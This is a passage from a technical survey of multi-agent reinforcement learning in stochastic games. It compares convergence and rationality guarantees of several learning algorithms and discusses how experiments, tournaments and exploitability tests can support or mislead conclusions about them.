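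2. On the slow timescale, the rewards cancel in the sum of the two tables. Each entry of $Q_1 + Q_2$ therefore moves toward $\gamma$ times the expected value of $h_1 + h_2$ in the next state, which is at most $\gamma \lambda D$ in size.
3. If $\lambda$ is also less than $1/\gamma$, then $\gamma \lambda D$ is less than $D$, and the bound keeps shrinking. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1.05$, it falls by 5.5% each time the argument repeats.
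4. Once $D$ is close to zero, each player's estimate of a state is close to the true value of that state's matrix game. The slow updates then amount to Shapley's method with a vanishing error, so the tables converge to their equilibrium values.

The theorem shows that the beliefs converge to a stationary equilibrium with probability one in every two-player zero-sum stochastic game where play returns to each state infinitely often. It does not bound how long this takes. This condition on visits holds if, whatever the players do, they always have some chance of getting from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps.

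In Sayin and colleagues' method, a weighted average of the opponent's past actions converges, but the players always choose pure actions. Their policies therefore never converge in a game whose equilibrium is mixed, and they fail Bowling and Veloso's convergence criterion for the same reason as ordinary fictitious play. They do well on the rationality criterion, because they earn a best-response payoff even against opponents whose strategies become stationary only in the limit.

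Players who don't know the rewards and transitions can use a version based on Q-learning, which updates only the entry for the joint action just played and chooses a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. Their beliefs end up near an equilibrium, at a distance at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. But the guarantee is weak at the settings Sayin and colleagues simulated, with $\gamma = 0.8$ and 2% exploration. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, their formula limits a player's gain from deviating to about 200, while no deviation could gain more than 10. Lowering the limit to 1 would take an exploration rate of about 0.01%. The simulations, in a game with three states and four actions per player, went much better than the formula guarantees. The value estimates approached the equilibrium values, though more slowly and with more noise than when the players knew the model.

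### Learning from one's own rewards

A player that can't see the opponent's actions can't form beliefs about them. It can still keep a value $q(s,a)$ for each of its own actions in each state, as an independent Q-learner does. But Q-learners play nearly pure strategies, so they never settle in matching pennies. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a learner that sees only the state, its own action and its own reward. It moves its policy gradually toward the smoothed best response $\sigma_\tau(q)$, which plays each action with probability proportional to $\exp(q/\tau)$ at temperature $\tau$.

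The learner works in rounds of $K$ steps. It holds its state values $v$ fixed during a round and makes two updates on every step and one at the end:

1. **Policy.** In every state, it moves its policy a small step toward the smoothed best response: $\pi(s) \leftarrow \pi(s) + \beta_k \left( \sigma_\tau(q(s)) - \pi(s) \right)$. It then draws its action $a$ from the new policy.
2. **Action values.** It receives a reward $r$, sees the next state $s'$, and updates the entry for the action just played: $q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha_k \left( r + \gamma v(s') - q(s,a) \right)$.
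3. **State values.** At the end of the round, it sets $v(s)$ to $\sum_a \pi(s,a) \, q(s,a)$, the payoff it now expects in that state.

For example, suppose a learner in matching pennies plays heads and tails with equal probability, and its action values are 0.4 for heads and −0.4 for tails. At $\tau = 0.5$, the smoothed best response is 83% heads. With $\beta_k = 0.01$, the policy moves to 50.3% heads.

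Chen and colleagues call the method doubly smoothed because it limits change in two ways. The small step $\beta_k$ keeps the policy nearly still while the action values adjust to the opponent. The temperature keeps every action's probability above zero, so the learner keeps sampling all of them. Within a round, $\beta_k$ is smaller than $\alpha_k$ by a constant factor, while Sayin and colleagues need the ratio to go to zero. A shrinking ratio slows learning because the slower updates limit the speed of the whole process. Freezing $v$ during each round separates strategies from values.

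### What the sample bounds promise

Chen and colleagues measure progress by the Nash gap, the total amount the two players could gain by each switching to a best response. In a zero-sum game with one state and payoffs between −1 and 1, the expected gap after $K$ steps is at most a constant times $1/K$, plus $2\tau \log A$, where $A$ is the larger number of actions. The players therefore need on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples to bring the first term below $\varepsilon$. With several states they need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms, which is the usual order for single-agent Q-learning. The rate is worse with several states because each player keeps its own state values, the two players' values do not sum to zero, and the error spreads through the calculation.

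The remaining term, the smoothing bias, does not shrink with more data. For two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, it is about 14 cents a round in a matrix game. With several states it is proportional to $\tau \log A / (1-\gamma)^2$, so a discount factor of 0.9 multiplies it by 100. The players approach a Nash distribution, in which each plays a smoothed best response to the other. This distribution may not be an equilibrium.

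The same rates and bias hold against a stationary opponent, so the learner is also only approximately rational. Suppose the opponent shows heads 70% of the time and $\tau = 0.5$. The learner ends up showing heads 83% of the time and earns about 13 cents a round less than it would by always showing heads. The formula's upper bound on this shortfall is 69 cents.

Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes learning much slower. The theorem for matrix games requires the ratio $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ to be at most proportional to the cube of the smallest probability that any action can have. With two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, that probability can be as low as two in a billion, so the constant in the proven $1/\varepsilon$ rate is enormous. The group's 2024 bound of order $\varepsilon^{-8}$ has no fixed bias, but the number of samples it requires grows much faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

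The bounds also apply only to the policy at the end of the last round. Each new round resets the policy to equal probabilities and the action values to zero, so a learner that kept starting rounds would never settle on one policy. To meet the convergence criterion in practice, the players would have to stop learning after an agreed number of rounds, and they could then no longer adapt to an opponent who changes.

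### Optimistic gradient play

Wei and colleagues proved that the policy itself converges, in an algorithm whose players also see only the state and their own rewards. Their starting point is a variant of gradient ascent called optimistic gradient play. If $r$ is the reward list and $P$ finds the nearest valid probability distribution, as in GIGA, the learner computes

$$\hat{x}' = P(\hat{x} + \eta r), \qquad x' = P(\hat{x}' + \eta r)$$

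and plays $x'$. It uses the latest reward list twice, on the assumption that the next one will be similar, but only the first step carries over to the next round.

The extra step stops the cycling in matching pennies. At $\eta = 0.01$, players who skip it spiral outward, and their squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 0.04% per round. If both players take it, the squared distance shrinks by 0.04% per round, so the distance halves about every 3,500 rounds. A player one step ahead of its own gradient turns around slightly earlier, which cancels the overshoot that pushes ordinary gradient learners outward.

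In games with several states, Wei and colleagues run one copy of this method in each state. The payoff table implied by the players' current policies would change abruptly whenever the policies changed in later states, so they add a critic, a separate estimate of each state's value that moves a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the way toward the current payoff. This fraction falls to zero over time while the policy's step size $\eta$ stays constant, so the strategies again move faster and faster relative to the values.

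The average squared distance between the policies and the set of equilibria then shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ iterations, apart from errors in estimating the rewards. When the players estimate rewards from play, getting that average below $\xi$ takes on the order of $1/\xi^4$ interactions. Since $\xi$ is a squared distance, halving the distance itself takes 256 times as many interactions. With ten states and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem also requires the step size $\eta$ to be at most one ten-millionth, so an iteration changes a probability by a few millionths at most.

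Wei and colleagues prove rationality with little extra work from their theorem for self-play. When player 2 follows a stationary policy, they replace it with an opponent who has only one action in each state, and build the average effect of the policy into the rewards and transitions. Player 1 never sees the opponent's actions, so it behaves the same way in both games. An opponent with one action trivially follows the algorithm, so the self-play theorem applies to the new game, where an equilibrium strategy for player 1 is a best response in the original game. The same argument works for any algorithm that converges in self-play in every zero-sum game and learns only from its own rewards. It does not work for AWESOME, which observes the opponent's actions and has to test for stationarity.

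Chen and colleagues object that the players need some coordination, because both must keep their policies fixed for the same stretch of play while they collect samples. Their own theorem requires something similar, since both players run rounds of the same length.

### Players with different learning rates

Daskalakis and colleagues use "two-timescale" to mean that the two players learn at different rates. Both use a basic policy gradient method, in which each player makes the actions it took in an episode more likely in proportion to its total reward. Each player sees only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. Gradient players with equal learning rates can cycle even in a matrix game, so one player must learn much more slowly than the other.

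The fast player then stays close to a best response to the slow one. The slow player in effect improves its payoff against an opponent who always plays a best response, which is the payoff an equilibrium policy maximizes in a zero-sum game. In the theorem, the slow player's learning rate is proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's to $\varepsilon^6$, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fast player's rate is about 30,000 times the slow player's if the constants are the same.

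The number of episodes grows polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, the size of the game, and a measure of how hard some states are to reach. But the guarantee is only that the slow player's policies are within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium value on average over the episodes. It doesn't ensure that the last policy is good, and it doesn't cover the fast player's policy. The players also have to agree in advance on who will be slow. Daskalakis and colleagues call a method strongly independent if it needs no such agreement, and they left open whether such a method could have similar guarantees. Wei and colleagues' symmetric algorithm came soon afterwards.

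Chen and colleagues describe methods with unequal roles as not rational, which seems too strong as a general claim. Against a stationary opponent, either player is running single-agent policy gradient, which finds a nearly optimal policy under similar conditions on exploration. The unequal learning rates are a problem in self-play, because two identical copies would learn at the same speed.

Yuksel Arslantas and colleagues studied the less extreme case of opponents who happen to learn differently. In 2023 they proved that learners from a family that includes fictitious play can converge in zero-sum stochastic games even if they use different learning rates, or if only one of them sees the other's actions or knows the model. The result requires a small enough discount factor.

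The table compares the zero-sum results when both players use the algorithm.

| Algorithm | What a player sees besides the state | What approaches equilibrium | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play (Sayin and colleagues) | Opponent's actions, own rewards | Beliefs; only approximately if the players must explore | Not known |
| Doubly smoothed best response (Chen and colleagues) | Own rewards | Policy at the end of the last round, up to the smoothing bias | Order $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples |
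| Optimistic gradient play (Wei and colleagues) | Own rewards | Current policies of both players | Order $1/\delta^8$ interactions for a distance $\delta$ |
| Policy gradient with unequal rates (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Own rewards | Slow player's policies, on average | Polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ |

### Games with identical interests

When all players receive the same reward, the moving target can disappear. Melo and Ribeiro (2007), in *Rational and Convergent Model-Free Adaptive Learning for Team Markov Games*, assume that every player sees the joint action. Each player runs Q-learning on joint actions and, like friend-Q, takes the maximum over all of them in the next state. The Q-table converges to the values of optimal joint play however the players behave while learning, as long as they keep trying every joint action in every state. Because the players see the same data, they all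 have the same table.

The players still have to choose the same optimal joint action. In Melo and Ribeiro's three-player example, each player picks a, b or c. The team earns 10 if all three pick the same letter, 5 if all three pick different letters, and −20 otherwise. Any choice of three different letters is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone lowers the reward to −20. Fictitious play can therefore get stuck there.

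Melo and Ribeiro's algorithm, coordinated Q-learning, combines the shared table with a method called biased adaptive play:

1. In each state, a player marks the joint actions whose estimated value is within a margin $\varepsilon_t$ of the best, and treats them as paying 1 and all others as paying 0.
2. It remembers the last $m$ joint actions in that state and draws a random sample of $K$ of them. With $N$ players, $m$ must be at least $K(N+2)$.
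3. If the sample contains a marked joint action and all the other players have been doing their parts of one throughout, the player does its own part of the most recent marked action.
4. Otherwise it plays a best response to the sampled frequencies and breaks ties at random.

The random samples let the players escape from patterns in which they repeatedly fail to coordinate. The margin $\varepsilon_t$ must shrink to zero, so that only optimal joint actions remain marked, but more slowly than the errors in the Q-values. If it shrank faster, noise could keep unmarking one of two equally good joint actions. Under these conditions, and with exploration that fades but never stops, the team settles on an optimal equilibrium with probability one. This is a stronger result than Claus and Boutilier's for independent learners, who may settle on a poor equilibrium.

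Melo and Ribeiro claim that their algorithm is also rational "by construction", but the theorem they cite covers only teams in which every player uses the algorithm. In their tests on the three-letter game, a learner whose two teammates always chose a and b settled on c, the best response. These tests had only one state, and the claim can fail in games with more states.

Suppose that in state 1 the learner can earn 5 and end the game or move to state 2, where the team earns 10 if both players choose their first action and nothing otherwise. The teammate follows a stationary policy and chooses its first action 10% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.9, the shared table gives moving to state 2 a value of 9, which is correct only if both players choose their first action there. The learner therefore moves on and earns at most 0.9 on average instead of 5. Sayin and colleagues' learner would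 avoid this mistake, because it values the next state by what it believes the other player will do there.

Lucas Baudin and Rida Laraki proved in 2022 that a family of fictitious-play procedures also converges to the set of stationary equilibria in discounted stochastic games with identical interests. Unlike Melo and Ribeiro's result, theirs does not guarantee the best equilibrium. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have developed symmetric policy gradient methods for potential games, a broader class in which a single function tracks how each player's payoff changes when that player deviates. Because this function can only rise as the players improve, convergence is easier to prove than in zero-sum games, where one player's improvement is the other's loss.

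### Why general-sum games are harder

Sayin and colleagues' result extends to games that are nearly zero-sum. If the two players' rewards always sum to at most $d$ in absolute value, the error in their Q-values is eventually at most $d(1+\gamma)/(\gamma(1-\gamma)^2)$. At a discount factor of 0.8, this bound allows an error of about 56 cents when the rewards' sum differs from zero by up to one cent, so it soon becomes useless as $d$ grows.

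Learning a value for each state fails in games that are far from zero-sum. Ozdaglar and colleagues explain that Shapley's method has no counterpart in general-sum games, because a matrix game with several equilibria has no single value to pass back to earlier states. Even when the value is clear, the Q-values may not determine the equilibrium policy, as in the two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues.

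Every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, but finding one seems to be computationally hard. Even in two-player matrix games, finding a Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable when the games are large. However, no-regret learners can quickly reach a weaker solution in those games, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a shared signal recommends actions, and no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it.

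Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2022 that even this weaker solution is hard to find in stochastic games if the policy must be stationary. The result holds for two-player games in which the players never move at the same time, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed accuracy. A shared signal does not help in such games because only one player acts in each state. A stationary recommendation there is a mixed strategy for that player, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

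This hardness result limits what algorithms that meet Bowling and Veloso's criteria can achieve. If an algorithm is rational and convergent in self-play, its players end up at a stationary equilibrium. An algorithm that reached one efficiently in every general-sum game would solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. The result does not rule out algorithms that converge very slowly, or fast ones for special classes such as zero-sum and team games.

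The same three researchers showed that the difficulty disappears if policies may depend on the time step, as long as the players share a source of randomness. Discounting makes rewards far in the future negligible, so the players can treat the game as ending after a fixed number of steps. They can then learn backward from the last step, so the values of later steps are settled before they learn an earlier one. Wei and colleagues similarly observe that in zero-sum games with a fixed length, convergence follows layer by layer. But a policy that depends on the time step is not stationary, so players who learn one do not meet the convergence criterion.

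## How the two properties are tested

Some convergence proofs for stochastic games require more rounds than any program could play, and WoLF-PHC has no convergence proof. Bab and Brafman (2008) complained in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* that the convergence results for such algorithms did not show how they perform in practice. Experiments can test rationality and convergence only indirectly, because both properties describe behavior in the limit and every experiment is finite. Experimenters therefore look for results that should follow if a property holds, such as a payoff close to the best possible one or a policy that has nearly stopped changing.

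### Playing a fixed opponent

The simplest test of rationality uses an opponent whose strategy never changes, because the experimenter can then calculate the best response in advance. Conitzer and Sandholm used a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays rock 40% of the time, paper 60% and scissors never. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Paper beats rock and ties with paper, so it scores $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$ on average.

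| Learner's policy | Average payoff | Shortfall | Distance from the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Always scissors | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One third each | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Always rock | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Conitzer and Sandholm measured distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the learned policy and the best response give to any one action. Distance matches the rationality criterion more closely than payoff does, because the criterion is about policies. But by distance, always playing scissors is worse than playing the equilibrium, even though it earns more, and just as bad as always playing rock. A test that reports only distance or only payoff can therefore give a misleading ranking.

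Scissors also makes it hard to learn the best response to this opponent. If rock's observed share is $f$, a learner that best-responds to observed frequencies estimates that paper is worth $0.5 + 0.5f$ and scissors $1 - f$, so it prefers paper only when $f$ is above one third. The true share is 40%, not far above that threshold. The learner still picks scissors about a quarter of the time after 20 observations, and it needs about 150 to cut that error rate to 5%. In Shapley's game, where the same opponent makes the best action worth 0.6 and the next best 0.4, about 65 observations are enough to reach 5%.

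Fictitious play found the best response very quickly in both games. AWESOME was slower because it starts with the equilibrium and has to reject it first. The opponent departs most from the equilibrium by never playing scissors, a difference of one third, but AWESOME allows differences of up to one half in its first epoch. After rejecting the equilibrium, AWESOME played paper for the rest of the run. This was partly luck, because its first pick after a rejection is random, with a one in three chance of being paper. When the run ended after 2,500 rounds, the safety margin was still far too wide to correct a wrong pick.

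Bowling and Veloso's definition also covers opponents that settle late, which are a harder test. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies shows heads 30% of the time for 1,000 rounds and 70% from then on. A learner that best-responds to the whole history needs about another 1,000 rounds before its count of heads overtakes its count of tails. If the change comes after 100,000 rounds, the learner needs about another 100,000. The learner is rational in both cases, but in the second it would fail a test that stopped at round 150,000. A learner that moves its estimate 5% of the way toward each new observation would change sides after about 14 rounds, but its estimate would keep fluctuating, so it would still choose tails occasionally no matter how long play continued.

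### Watching policies settle

Bowling tested WoLF-PHC mainly in self-play. Because the algorithm is rational, two copies that converge must converge to an equilibrium, so he only had to show that they converge. He plotted their policies over time and compared them with those of plain PHC, which has no variable learning rate. He set the learning rates by hand, with little tuning, and let them shrink during play. In the matrix games he kept the losing rate at only twice the winning rate, to slow WoLF-PHC down and make the policies' spiral toward equilibrium visible.

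| Game and opponent | Losing rate ÷ winning rate | Steps | Result for WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, self-play | 2 | 1,000,000 | Swings around 50% heads get steadily smaller |
| Rock-paper-scissors, self-play | 2 | 1,000,000 | Spirals in toward one third each |
| Gridworld, self-play | 4 | 100,000 | Settles on one of two pure equilibria |
| Three-player matching pennies, self-play | 2 | 1,000,000 | Does not converge |
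| Three-player matching pennies, self-play | 3 | 100,000 | Converges |
| Rock-paper-scissors, against PHC | 2 | 1,000,000 | Both players converge, but more slowly than in self-play |

Plain PHC did not settle in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, so in those games the comparison isolates the effect of the variable rate.

In the gridworld game, PHC and WoLF-PHC both found one of the two pure equilibria. Two agents start in separate corners of a small grid and try to reach a goal on the opposite wall. A move north from the start succeeds only half the time, so each agent would rather step sideways first, but if both do, they block each other. In each pure equilibrium, one agent steps sideways and the other tries to go north. Bowling concluded that PHC has trouble converging mainly in competitive games, and that the variable learning rate does no harm in other games.

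The three-player game is the only one in the table where the outcome depended on the ratio of the two rates. Bowling's explanation is that a change in one player's strategy has to pass through an extra player before it affects the first player's own best response. At a ratio of 2, WoLF-PHC appears to converge in both two-player matrix games but fails to in the three-player game, so success in a few small games is weak evidence that it will converge in another.

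The run against PHC agrees with the corollary to the WoLF-IGA theorem.

### Training a challenger against a frozen policy

Plots of policies work for games with two or three actions. Grid soccer has 760 states with five actions each, and its equilibrium is not obvious, so experimenters measure the learned policy's exploitability, which is how much an opponent trained against a frozen copy of the policy can gain beyond the equilibrium value. In matching pennies with a one-dollar stake, a player who shows heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 20 cents a round, because an opponent who always shows the winning side earns that much on average. In a zero-sum game, the two players' exploitabilities add up to the duality gap.

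For some large games, one can work out by hand how much a policy loses to the best reply. Bowling gives the example of Goofspiel, in which two players each hold cards numbered 1 to 13 and use them to bid for the cards of a third suit. These come up one at a time and are worth their number in points. Against any deterministic policy, an opponent can play the card one higher each time and give up only one prize, so the policy loses by at least 65 points. A player who picks cards at random loses by only 28 on average against the best reply.

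In his 1994 soccer experiments, Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. One policy of each kind learned against a random player and the other against a copy of itself. He then tested each policy against a random player, a simple hand-written deterministic program, and a Q-learner trained specifically to beat that policy while it was frozen. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

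| Policy | Random player | Hand-written program | Its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained in self-play | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Q-learning, trained in self-play | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0 |

All four policies did about equally well against the random player. The self-trained Q-learner did best against the hand-written program, but Littman attributed this to luck because it had happened on a defense that worked perfectly against that program. Neither Q-learner won any games against its challenger, because for any deterministic attacker in this game, some defender can always block it. The minimax-Q policies came much closer to winning the 50% of games that an equilibrium policy would win.

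Bowling adapted the test for learners that may circle the equilibrium. A circling policy can be close to the equilibrium at the moment when the experimenter freezes it and far away soon afterwards. Suppose a player of matching pennies swings smoothly between 20% and 80% heads. Its exploitability ranges from 0 to 60 cents, and if the experimenter freezes it at a random moment, there is about an 11% chance of measuring less than 10 cents. The procedure was as follows:

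1. Train the learner for one million steps.
2. Freeze the policy and train a Q-learning challenger against it.
3. Continue the original training for another 250,000 steps, and repeat the evaluation every 50,000 steps.
4. Score the run by the worst of these results.
5. Average over fifty training runs.

In self-play, WoLF-PHC did better than PHC, whether PHC used WoLF-PHC's winning rate or its losing rate, so the benefit came from changing the rate at the right time. Doubling the training to two million steps improved WoLF-PHC further, while PHC barely changed even after three million, which suggests that its policies were still oscillating. All the differences in ranking were statistically significant. WoLF-PHC also learned policies fairly close to the equilibrium when it trained against PHC or an ordinary Q-learner, and more training helped in those cases too.

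Bowling judged that WoLF-PHC approached the equilibrium about as fast as minimax-Q, which had won 37.5% of its games against a challenger after the same number of steps. This is impressive because WoLF-PHC does not observe its opponent's actions or compute an equilibrium, but the comparison is loose. Littman cut the learning rate exponentially from 1 to 0.01 over the million steps, which Bowling found too fast for WoLF-PHC. Bowling also used WoLF-PHC's worst result from several checkpoints, while Littman tested minimax-Q only at the end of training, so the scoring probably favored minimax-Q.

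A challenger gives only a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, because it may stop learning before it finds the policy's worst weakness. A policy with low exploitability may also still be changing, since a player can move among equally safe policies, as in Moon's zero-sum game.

### Three measurements of the same play

Conitzer and Sandholm measured convergence in self-play by the frequencies of a player's actions over the whole history, by the frequencies over the last 500 rounds, and by the policy the player was actually using. Both of their games, rock-paper-scissors and Shapley's game, have an equilibrium in which each player chooses each action with probability one third.

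| Measurement | Fictitious play, rock-paper-scissors | Fictitious play, Shapley's game | AWESOME, both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Approaches the equilibrium | Never settles | Approaches the equilibrium |
| Last 500 rounds | Stays fairly close to it | Ends up as far from it as possible | Stays close, with some noise |
| Actual policy | Always a single action | Always a single action | Exactly the equilibrium |

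AWESOME did well in these runs because it never rejected the equilibrium it had computed before play began. The runs therefore tested whether it would keep playing the equilibrium, not whether it could learn to play it. Some noise in its action frequencies over 500 rounds is unavoidable, because even a player who chooses each action with probability one third will typically have frequencies about two percentage points away from one third.

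Whether fictitious play appears to converge can depend on whether play is averaged over a 500-round window or over the whole history. In Shapley's game, a run of a single action can fill the window after roughly 1,000 rounds. In matching pennies the runs grow more slowly, which can hide the cycling. At round 2,500 a run lasts only about 140 rounds, so the window still contains a mixture of heads and tails, and a test that ended there would suggest that both averages converge. Runs reach 500 rounds only at about round 31,000. From then on, some windows would contain only heads or only tails, while the whole-history average would be closer to fifty-fifty than ever.

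Conitzer and Sandholm reject the argument that the average policy is good enough because a player can always stop learning and play it from then on. They reply that such a player has not learned to play the game during the learning phase, and that once it stops learning, it can no longer respond if the opponent changes. A player that stops also cannot reach the exact equilibrium in games whose equilibrium probabilities are irrational numbers, since no finite number of rounds produces such a frequency.

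### Tournaments

In a tournament, every algorithm plays every other, and itself, in many games. Powers and Shoham ran one using games from GAMUT, a program that generates games of many standard types, from the prisoner's dilemma to random payoff tables. They entered seven learning algorithms (including WoLF-PHC, a Q-learner and their own algorithm) and four fixed strategies. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and they scored only the average payoff over the last 20,000.

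After 180,000 rounds of practice, all the learners did about equally well against the fixed strategies. The main differences appeared when learners met opponents that took advantage of their willingness to adapt. Bully, one of the fixed strategies, commits to the action that gives it the highest payoff, assuming the opponent will respond to it. In the game of chicken, each player either dares or yields. If both dare, each gets 0. If both yield, each gets 2. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Bully always dares, so a rational learner eventually yields and gets 1 a round while Bully gets 4. The learner passes the rationality test but scores badly in the tournament. Bully does not adapt when it plays a copy of itself, and both Bully strategies finished near the bottom in self-play.

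Powers and Shoham's algorithm, which switches between a best response, a bullying strategy and the minimax strategy, came out ahead in nearly all the games. It did less well against a mixed version of Bully, because it always gives way to that strategy, and it came a close second in self-play.

Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014) reached a different conclusion in a larger tournament, reported in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*. They ran eleven algorithms on 600 GAMUT games with two to ten actions per player, for 72,600 matches of 100,000 rounds each, and recorded the last 10,000 rounds of each match. They scaled each game's payoffs to between 0 and 1.

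Ordinary Q-learning had the highest average payoff, at 0.714. It was statistically tied with $\text{RV}_{\sigma(t)}$ (0.710), Banerjee and Peng's successor to ReDVaLeR, and both scored significantly higher than every other algorithm, including AWESOME, GIGA-WoLF and the winner of the earlier tournament. A player choosing at random averaged 0.480. Q-learning also had the lowest average regret, at 0.008 a round, although it has no general no-regret guarantee, unlike the gradient algorithms GIGA-WoLF and $\text{RV}_{\sigma(t)}$. Against fictitious play, it had zero regret in every game.

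The tournament also tested algorithms against the properties their designers had proved or aimed for:

- Minimax-Q is supposed to secure at least the payoff that a player can guarantee itself. It fell short in 28.9% of its runs, compared with 1.8% for Q-learning. Zawadzki and colleagues suspect that cautious play kept it from learning the payoffs accurately.
- AWESOME nearly always reached an equilibrium of the matrix game in self-play, as its theorem promises. It still earned less against itself than against other algorithms, because the equilibrium it had precomputed was often worse for both players than another one.
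- Fictitious play is rational, but in games that reward players for choosing different actions, two copies often kept choosing the same one. Some algorithm took exactly the wrong action in every recorded round of 440 runs, and nearly half of those runs involved fictitious play, AWESOME or the earlier tournament's winner playing itself in such a game.

Zawadzki and colleagues also found that, for every algorithm, runs that ended closer to an equilibrium had higher rewards on average. The clearest exception was the traveler's dilemma, a game whose only equilibrium is one of its worst outcomes.

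Neither tournament tests rationality or convergence directly. A high average payoff against adaptive opponents depends on how those opponents react and on the mix of games. In Zawadzki and colleagues' set, 58.5% of the games had only one equilibrium, so in most of them learners did not have to agree on one of several. Scoring only the final rounds also ignores payoffs lost during early learning, which suits criteria that set no deadline but not a player who cares about those losses.

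### How a test can mislead

In the larger tournament, Zawadzki and colleagues called a run stable if the frequencies of the joint actions in the two halves of the recorded rounds differed by less than 0.02. Two players who cycle regularly can pass this test, because both halves contain the same mixture of actions. Players who never change their policies can also fail it by chance, as two players who always chose at random did in 8% of their runs. Even GIGA-WoLF, the least stable algorithm by this test, was stable in 87% of its runs, but its policy may still have been changing in those runs.

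Exploration can obscure the result of a rationality test. Bowling's learners kept every action's probability at or above a fixed minimum of 5% divided by the number of actions, although the theorems need exploration to fade. This makes no difference at the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, where every action is far above the minimum. In the gridworld, each of the four moves keeps a probability of at least 1.25%, so the policy can never quite reach a pure equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round, such a learner would average at most 95 cents against an opponent who always plays rock, however long it trained.

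Stopping exploration early can make a learner's play look steady. In the larger tournament, the Q-learner made about 400 exploratory moves in the match, almost all of them long before the recorded rounds. In a game with ten actions, that is about 40 tries per action. Its play looked steady partly because it had mostly stopped checking whether other actions had become better.

Shrinking step sizes can make a learner look convergent when it is not. If a learner's policy moves by at most $0.01 \times 0.99^t$ in round $t$, then after 500 rounds all its remaining steps together cannot change a probability by even one percentage point, so the policy freezes wherever it happens to be. A plot can also mislead when the steps shrink slowly enough for the learner to keep moving forever. In Bowling's matching pennies experiment, a player's step size while winning was $1/(20{,}000 + t)$, where $t$ counts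 how often the player has chosen the action it just played. If it shows each side about half the time, a winning player can move its probability of heads by at most about 20 percentage points in the last 100,000 of a million rounds, compared with about 250 points of back-and-forth movement in the first 100,000. Each swing takes longer than the one before, so the curve flattens whether or not the players are getting closer to the equilibrium. WoLF-PHC's swings also became smaller, which is convincing evidence of convergence because PHC's steps shrank in the same way and its swings did not become smaller.

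Small steps can also make a rational algorithm look irrational. Zawadzki and colleagues ran GIGA-WoLF in matches of 100,000 rounds, using step sizes that Bowling had chosen for his 2004 experiments to produce smooth curves over a million rounds. Suppose a GIGA-WoLF player with accurate reward estimates faces a fixed opponent, and one of its two actions earns 0.1 more than the other. If it starts at fifty-fifty, it would choose the better action only about 65% of the time after 100,000 rounds. Its low ranking in the tournament is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm itself. Zawadzki and colleagues also found that the published settings for $\text{RV}_{\sigma(t)}$ performed very poorly and replaced them with more aggressive ones, so its high ranking partly reflects that choice. Q-learning has only three settings, all easy to choose.

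Different implementations of the same algorithm can also behave differently. Zawadzki and colleagues compared their version of AWESOME with the original program in ten games, with 100 runs of each against a random player. The payoffs differed significantly in three of the games, all in favor of their version, and they could not find the cause. Their version of Powers and Shoham's algorithm followed the published pseudocode, whose test for a fixed opponent differs from the one in the program Powers and Shoham ran. This may partly explain why their version did worse in the second tournament.

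Many published results also rest on very few runs. Conitzer and Sandholm's plots show one run per match. Bowling's policy plots each show a single "prototypical" run, though he reports very similar results from many others. If an algorithm fails to converge in 10% of its runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 29 successful runs in a row to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. The risk of being misled is greatest in games with several equilibria, such as the team games of Claus and Boutilier, where different runs end in different outcomes.

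Zawadzki and colleagues also ran each match only once. They wanted averages over many games, and they proved that for a fixed amount of computing time, running many different matches once each gives a more precise average than running fewer matches several times. However, one run per match is not enough to estimate how often a particular pair of algorithms converges in a particular game.

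## Objections to the criteria and the replacements proposed

Powers and Shoham argue that Bowling and Veloso's criteria are the wrong goals for a learner, and Conitzer and Sandholm offer the fullest defense of them. Experiments can't settle whether a designer should want a learner to meet the criteria, though they can suggest that it does. Most of the dispute is about repeated games, where players can reward and punish each other over time.

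### Settling down can cost payoff

Powers and Shoham object to the convergence criterion because some good ways of playing never settle on a stationary policy. Their first example is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. Two Tit-for-Tat players, who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, cooperate forever and earn 3 a round. Two learners that are rational and convergent in self-play must end up at the only Nash equilibrium, where both defect and earn 1 a round.

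The example of two Tit-for-Tat players is an objection to the rationality criterion more than to the convergence criterion. Bowling's definition of convergence depends only on the probabilities with which a player chooses actions, and these two players use the same probabilities in every round. They fail the rationality criterion because each faces an opponent who has settled on cooperating, and the best response to that in the payoff table is to defect.

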